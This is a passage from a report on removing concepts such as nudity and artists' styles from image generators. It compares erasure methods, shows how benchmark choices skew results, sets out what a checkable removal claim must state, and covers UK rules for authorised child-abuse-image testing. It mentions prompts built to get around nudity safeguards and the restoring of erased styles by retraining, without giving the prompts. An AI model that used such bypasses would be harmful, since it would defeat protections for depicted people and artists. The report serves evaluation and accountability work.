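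The averages hide some failures here too. ESD removed most of the nudity on Stable Diffusion 3 without lowering the CLIP score, but it cut the score to 14.54 when removing Van Gogh's style. CeFlune lowered Stable Diffusion 1.4's CLIP score from 25.75 to 19.58 when removing parachutes, although its average on that model looks good.

Farashah and colleagues tested three methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5, using prompts designed to get around safeguards against nudity. The original model produced nudity for 42.8% of the prompts.

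| Method | Nudity | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 24.9% | 8.87 | 32.12 |
| SAFREE | 25.1% | 9.80 | 31.88 |
| TEA | 7.5% | 11.03 | 31.13 |

On Stable Diffusion 3.5, TEA removed by far the most nudity but scored worst on both measures of utility. It cut nudity by 82%, compared with about 99% on version 1.4.

They also removed the styles of Van Gogh and the contemporary illustrator Kelly McKernan from version 3.5, and measured how much pictures changed on a scale where 0 means no visible difference. Removing Van Gogh with TEA changed his pictures by 0.46 and other artists' by 0.26. The gap was much smaller for McKernan, at 0.39 against 0.30. Removing her style with DES changed other artists' pictures almost as much as her own, by 0.40 against 0.41. Two artists are too few for a general rule, but a method that works precisely on Van Gogh may not do so for a living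 illustrator.

Older methods also often failed in tests on FLUX. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (October 2026) removed several objects at once and reports that every earlier method tested left the targets recognisable in about 75% or more of pictures. Its own method reduced this to 16.3%. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (September 2026) improved an existing method for removing nudity from FLUX by changing how it chooses the starting noise during training. This strengthened the erasure and restored some of the match between pictures and prompts that the original method had lost, but some nudity remained.

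The trade-off has eased somewhat for the best new methods. On Stable Diffusion 3, SalUn and CeFlune removed over 90% of the targets on average, and pictures still matched ordinary captions about as well as before. But tests with everyday captions can miss damage to related concepts, and Li and colleagues tested related styles only on Stable Diffusion 1.4. After CeFlune removed Van Gogh's style from that version, a classifier recognised five other painters' styles in 77.2% of pictures, down from 93.8%. CeFlune's average erasure rate also fell, from 96.2% to 83.9%, when it removed five concepts together.

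### When researchers choose their own tests

Most of the newer results come from researchers who were introducing a method and chose the concepts, prompts, detectors and rivals themselves. These choices can decide the outcome. Three studies that used UCE to remove nudity from the first generation of Stable Diffusion got completely different results:

- In *VisualErase*, it reduced nudity from 35.6% of pictures to 0%.
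- In Li and colleagues' tests, it reduced nudity from 75% to 21%.
- In Moon and colleagues' benchmark, nudity hardly changed, from 51.5% to 51.4%.

This is partly because *VisualErase* counted only explicit anatomy, while Li and colleagues' detector also counted feet and bellies. Moon and colleagues had UCE remove nudity, violence and disturbing content at once, which is harder.

Studies also disagree about which methods preserve other content. In Moon and colleagues' benchmark, UCE barely damaged concepts related to the artists it removed. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the same four categories but reports that UCE damages other content, especially in the style category. The paper ranks methods by a harmonic mean, and its own method comes first in all four categories. *TILDE* (2026) reports that versions of ESD preserve other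 content but rarely erase enough. In Moon and colleagues' benchmark, ESD erased more on average than any method except Receler, but kept only 26.0% of related concepts.

This can happen without dishonesty, because researchers know how to tune their own method, often run the others with default settings, and are more likely to publish when their method wins. Upman and colleagues copied the competing methods' scores from the paper that introduced AdaVD instead of rerunning the methods.

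Results that count against a paper's own method deserve more trust. Li and colleagues report that on Stable Diffusion 3, SalUn kept images closer to their captions than their own method, CeFlune, did. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) reports that two competing methods, DUO and STEREO, resisted recovery by embedding search better than its own method did, though they damaged other content more. A provider choosing a method can learn more from these results than from the averages, but it still has to test the candidates on its own model, with the concept it wants to remove.

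## What must a removal claim state so that others can check it?

The claim "We have removed nudity" is almost impossible to disprove. If a user obtains a nude drawing, the provider can answer that it meant only photographs, that the user bypassed a filter, or that the drawing came from an earlier version. The provider can make the claim testable by stating in advance which kinds of images it covers, whether it holds when users try to bypass filters, and which version of the service it applies to.

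| Part of the claim | What the provider should state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | The weights, the sampling process, the filters, or a combination | People who download the model expect protection that only the website has |
| Definition | Which pictures count, with borderline examples | The provider can redefine any failure as permitted |
| Requests | Where the prompts came from, and how often they produce the concept without the removal | Harmless prompts improve the score |
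| Access and effort | The product, account type and settings, and how many tries each tester had | Readers take a rate for single tries as a rate for persistent users |
| Detector | Who or what judged the pictures, and how often they were wrong | Failures that the detector misses count as successes |
| Number of tests | Counts as well as percentages | Readers can't calculate the sampling error |
| Utility | Permitted requests blocked, and damage to other content | A service that blocks everything looks perfect |
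| Date and version | The model, the filters and the day of the test | The result describes a system that no longer exists |

A removal claim needs to give the model's version as well as its name, because a provider can reuse the name. OpenAI published the card for Images 2.5 on 8 September 2026 and released Images 2.6 on 4 November, and both versions have models named Sunburst and Flare. After the November release, the statement "Sunburst shows an unsafe picture for 1.09% of test prompts" could refer to either version. A provider can also change its filters without changing the model's version number, so a claim about a service needs a date as well.

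### A weak and an adequate claim about nudity

The weak claim is "We have removed nudity from our image generator." An adequate one, with an invented company and invented figures, might read:

> On 1 December 2026 we tested the image generator on our website (model 3.2, filters 14) from ordinary adult accounts. The model can still draw nudity, so we rely on one filter for requests and another for finished pictures. Nudity means visible genitals, anus or female nipples in any medium, including art and medical drawings. We sent 3,000 English prompts intended to produce nudity, once each, and half of them did not mention nudity. The prompts produced nudity 2,100 times with the filters off and 12 times with them on (0.4%, 95% interval 0.2% to 0.7%). Two people looked at every picture. Five hired testers then had two hours each to obtain a nude picture with any wording, and two succeeded. The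 filters also blocked 90 of 3,000 requests (3%) for permitted subjects such as swimwear, wrestling and childbirth classes. We did not test uploaded photographs, other languages or our programming interface.

This claim is adequate, whether or not the result is good, because someone else could repeat the test and get a different answer. A parent choosing a drawing tool may care more that two of the five testers succeeded than about the 0.4%. Readers can also use the figure of 2,100 to calculate that the filters stopped about 99.4% of the nude pictures.

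People can check every picture here because the filters leave only about 900. Suppose the company had instead relied on a detector, and people had checked 100 of the pictures it passed and found no nudity. By the rule of three, up to 3% of the passed pictures could be nude. That would be about 27 more failures, over twice the number in the claim.

### A weak and an adequate claim about a style

For an artist's style, a weak claim would be "Our model does not copy living artists." The adequate version below concerns an invented illustrator, N., and an open-weight model:

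> On 1 December 2026 we edited the weights of model 3.2, which anyone can download, to remove the style of the illustrator N. Five illustrators who do not work for us judged unlabelled pictures by comparing them with 20 of her works. We counted a picture as her style if at least three of them said it was. We used the same 600 prompts and seeds before and after the edit. With 300 prompts that name her, including misspellings and a Japanese spelling, her style appeared in 183 pictures before the edit and 9 after. With 300 prompts that describe her work without naming her, it appeared in 66 before and 45 after. The judges also attributed 6 of 300 pictures in other styles to her. When we requested the styles of ten similar illustrators, the model produced the right style in 174 of 300 pictures before the edit and 147 after. Training the edited model on 20 of her pictures restored her style within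 ten minutes.

The edit cut the use of N.'s style by 95% when the prompt contained her name, but by only 32% when it described her work. After the edit, judges saw her style in 3% of pictures prompted with her name. They also saw it in 2% of pictures that were never meant to have it, so the first figure could hardly be better. The company has mostly stopped her name from producing her style, but the service can still produce it from a description. Readers of the weak claim would not have learned this, or that the edit damaged the styles of similar illustrators and was easy to undo.

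### What the system cards leave out

OpenAI's two system cards from April and September 2026 contain several parts of an adequate claim, but not the same ones.

| Part | Images 2.0 card, April | Images 2.5 card, September |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Describes the filters, and training that makes thinking mode turn forbidden requests into permitted pictures | Describes the filters and the filtering of training data |
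| Definition | "Violates our policy", with no results by category | Results for nine categories, with little on where their limits lie |
| Requests | Written to produce violations, but unpublished | The same |
| Access and effort | Instant and thinking modes, with no figure for persistent users | Two models, with no figure for persistent users |
| Detector | Consensus of ten automated judgements, with no error rate | Automated labels that "may contain errors", with no error rate |
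| Number of tests | Full counts | Percentages only |
| Utility | No rate of wrongly refused requests | No rate of wrongly refused requests |
| Date and version | Stated | Stated |

The first thing to ask about a claim to have removed nudity is how many sexual prompts the developer tested. Readers can't find this number in either of OpenAI's cards, because the April card doesn't break its counts down by category and the September card lists categories but gives no counts.

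The September categories don't include artistic style, so an illustrator can't tell from these cards whether the service still refuses requests for her style or how often it produces the style anyway.

The missing refusal rate is harder to excuse, because OpenAI has published one before. In March 2025 it reported how many permitted requests went through with and without the chat model's refusals. The 2026 cards instead give the share of prompts that led to a safe picture. All those prompts were attempts to obtain something forbidden, so a service could score equally well while refusing every request for a breastfeeding poster.

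These gaps concern only versions 2.0 and 2.5. Images 2.6 has its own system card, which covers safety evaluations and safeguards, according to OpenAI's list of publications. That card is the place to start when judging the current service.

OpenAI has also reported in more detail elsewhere. Its November model card for the classifier that detects child abuse images has separate sections on definitions, the make-up of the data, duplicate removal, results by demographic group and known limitations. A card for an image service could follow the same outline.

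Other companies' statements include less detail that outsiders can check. X at least named the content and the product in its January promise about revealing clothing, so Reuters could test it. Stability AI's mention of safeguards at the "model level" is too vague to test.

### Who can check a claim?

Anyone with an account can test a hosted service by sending it requests, as Reuters and the Guardian did. These tests can measure how often the whole service produces the concept and how often it refuses something harmless. They can't show whether a picture is missing because a filter blocked it, the chat model rewrote the request, or the image model is unable to draw it. An outsider can therefore check a claim that users rarely receive nudity, but not a claim that the model can't draw it.

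The provider may also change the service during the test. To check for this, an outsider can send the same 50 prompts at the beginning and the end, and treat a large difference in the results as a sign that the service changed. Outsiders also need to prove where a picture came from. OpenAI attaches provenance data to its pictures and adds SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. These marks should make it harder for a company to dismiss a reported failure as a fake.

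Testers can lose their accounts because a provider's terms may forbid attempts to obtain banned content, whatever the motive, and its monitoring can't easily distinguish a researcher from an abuser. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) says the company bans anyone who tries to generate child abuse images and reports the person to NCMEC. In November 2026 OpenAI added a warning for people who look for such material in ChatGPT. Newsroom America reports that the company also removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours, so a tester would lose the record of the test.

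For legal content, a provider could solve much of this by promising not to suspend or sue people who test in good faith and report what they find. Anyone testing whether a service will undress a person in a photograph also needs that person's consent, or they may break English law.

Checking what changed inside a hosted service requires more access. An auditor would need to run the model with its filters off, see which filter blocked each request, and label a sample of the pictures that the detector passed. Providers decide who gets this access. In December 2026 the UK business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of the most advanced AI models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He warned that rules adopted by Britain alone could restrict its access to technology developed abroad.

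Under Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, staff of the regulator Ofcom and people who assist them have a defence to the offences on image generators if they act as part of Ofcom's online safety work. The defence protects Ofcom when it handles an undressing tool, but doesn't oblige a provider to hand over a model.

Open-weight models are much easier to check. Anyone can run the published weights, and if the original version is also public, they can repeat the comparison in the invented claim about N. Outsiders still can't check a statement about training data unless the developer releases the data.

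### Testing for child abuse images

Testing whether a model can produce sexual images of children creates an illegal picture if the model produces one. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that this makes it unlawful in the United States to test models with such material, even if it is simulated. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, describes a similar obstacle in Britain. According to its *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, most companies have had to rely on "indirect and imperfect methods".

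One indirect test is to check separately whether a model can draw nude adults and whether it can draw children. If it can do both, the developer should assume it can combine them. A provider can also send written requests to its request filter with the image model disconnected, which measures the filter's recall without making a picture. Neither test measures how often the whole service would fail, so a provider that claims to prevent nude images of children should say which indirect test it used.

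#### The British scheme for authorised testers

In November 2025, the UK government proposed a way around the obstacle in an amendment to the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act. The government argues in its policy paper that without direct tests, developers can't identify when safeguards fail or verify that a fix works. The amendment lets ministers make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to the relevant offences.

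The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which traces abuse images online, as possible testers. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, adds extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent to the scheme. Authorised testers could therefore also test requests to undress people.

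AISI expects the government to authorise only a few organisations. AISI will work with the Home Office and outside experts on conditions to keep the material from leaking, limit what testers may do and protect their wellbeing.

The bill became law on 29 April 2026, but only some of its provisions took effect on 29 June. By early December the government did not appear to have made the regulations or named any testers, so there is no sign that anyone has tested a model under the scheme.

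Even once it starts, the scheme will allow tests but not require them. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that some campaigners wanted it to go further. AISI says that checks before release can't fully prevent misuse, especially of open-weight models that offenders run and adapt on their own computers. Outsiders will also have to trust the testers more than usual, because nobody without authorisation can repeat the test or look at the pictures.

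The nearest American counterpart is a New York bill that OpenAI supported, the Child Sexual Abuse Material Prevention Act. It would protect companies doing responsible work to detect and reduce such material, but a state law couldn't protect them from federal charges. In the EU, national criminal law governs possession of these images. The EU ban may therefore require a provider to show that its safeguards work, while the law of the country where it tests forbids the most direct way of showing this.

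### Is there an official way to measure removal?

The main EU and UK rules on image generators don't prescribe a test. The EU ban leaves the choice open, and the British Act doesn't specify a test for its defence of "all reasonable steps". The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) is non-statutory guidance for police, so it can't set a pass mark that binds a court.

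The law firm Wiggin points out that the Act lets ministers make regulations to reduce the risks of illegal AI-generated content. They might use this power to require a particular test, but the Act doesn't make them do so.

The closest thing to an official measure applies to detectors. Ofcom can order a company to search for child abuse images, but only with approved software that meets the government's accuracy standards. Those standards came into force in September 2026, and by mid-November Ofcom had not announced that any tool met them, according to *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026). A tool that met them would give a provider a detector with officially checked accuracy for one concept, but the provider would still have to choose the requests, the number of tests and the measure of utility.

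Similar standards for other content may be a long way off. Martin reports that Ofcom had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools that detect child abuse images, and that it dropped a plan to make platforms detect fraud automatically. Even for child abuse images, AISI and Thorn's safety protocol, which advises developers and hosting sites on preventing misuse, lists reliable detection in a model's output as an unsolved problem.

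Until an official test exists, a provider can use a research benchmark such as *EMMA*, or the I2P prompts for nudity. This makes results easier to compare, but they are also subject to the benchmark's weaknesses, such as the many harmless prompts in I2P.

### Should providers publish their test prompts?

Without the prompts, nobody can repeat a test or judge how difficult it was. OpenAI calls its prompts "challenging", but readers cannot check this. Publishing the prompts would also let others find what the company forgot to test, such as prompts in Spanish or requests in the style of a living illustrator.

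The main argument against publishing the test prompts is that developers can tune their systems to them. If engineers repeatedly fix the failures on one list of prompts, even in good faith, the score on that list improves faster than the service does. Publishing prompts that get past the filters also shows people how to make forbidden pictures, at least until the provider fixes the weakness.

A provider that keeps its list of test prompts private can still tune its service to them. An independent organisation can prevent this by holding the list instead, provided that it sends new prompts each time or the provider doesn't keep the old ones.

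A provider can get most of the benefits of both publishing and hiding test prompts by splitting the set at random. Suppose it publishes 1,000 prompts and an outside organisation holds back another 1,000. If a later version fails on 2 of the published prompts and 30 of the hidden ones, the developers have almost certainly tuned it to the published half, and 3% is the better estimate of its failure rate. The organisation can also publish a cryptographic hash of the hidden file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a word. An auditor who later receives the file can recompute the hash to check that the list is the same.

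How much to publish should depend on the concept. A list of prompts for Van Gogh's style or for churches does not help anyone do harm, so a provider has little reason to withhold more than the half it needs to detect tuning. A provider can publish the prompts that got past the removal of nudity once it has fixed the weakness they exposed. Prompts for sexual images of children should stay with the provider and authorised testers, who can still publish how many prompts they tried, how they wrote them and how many got through.
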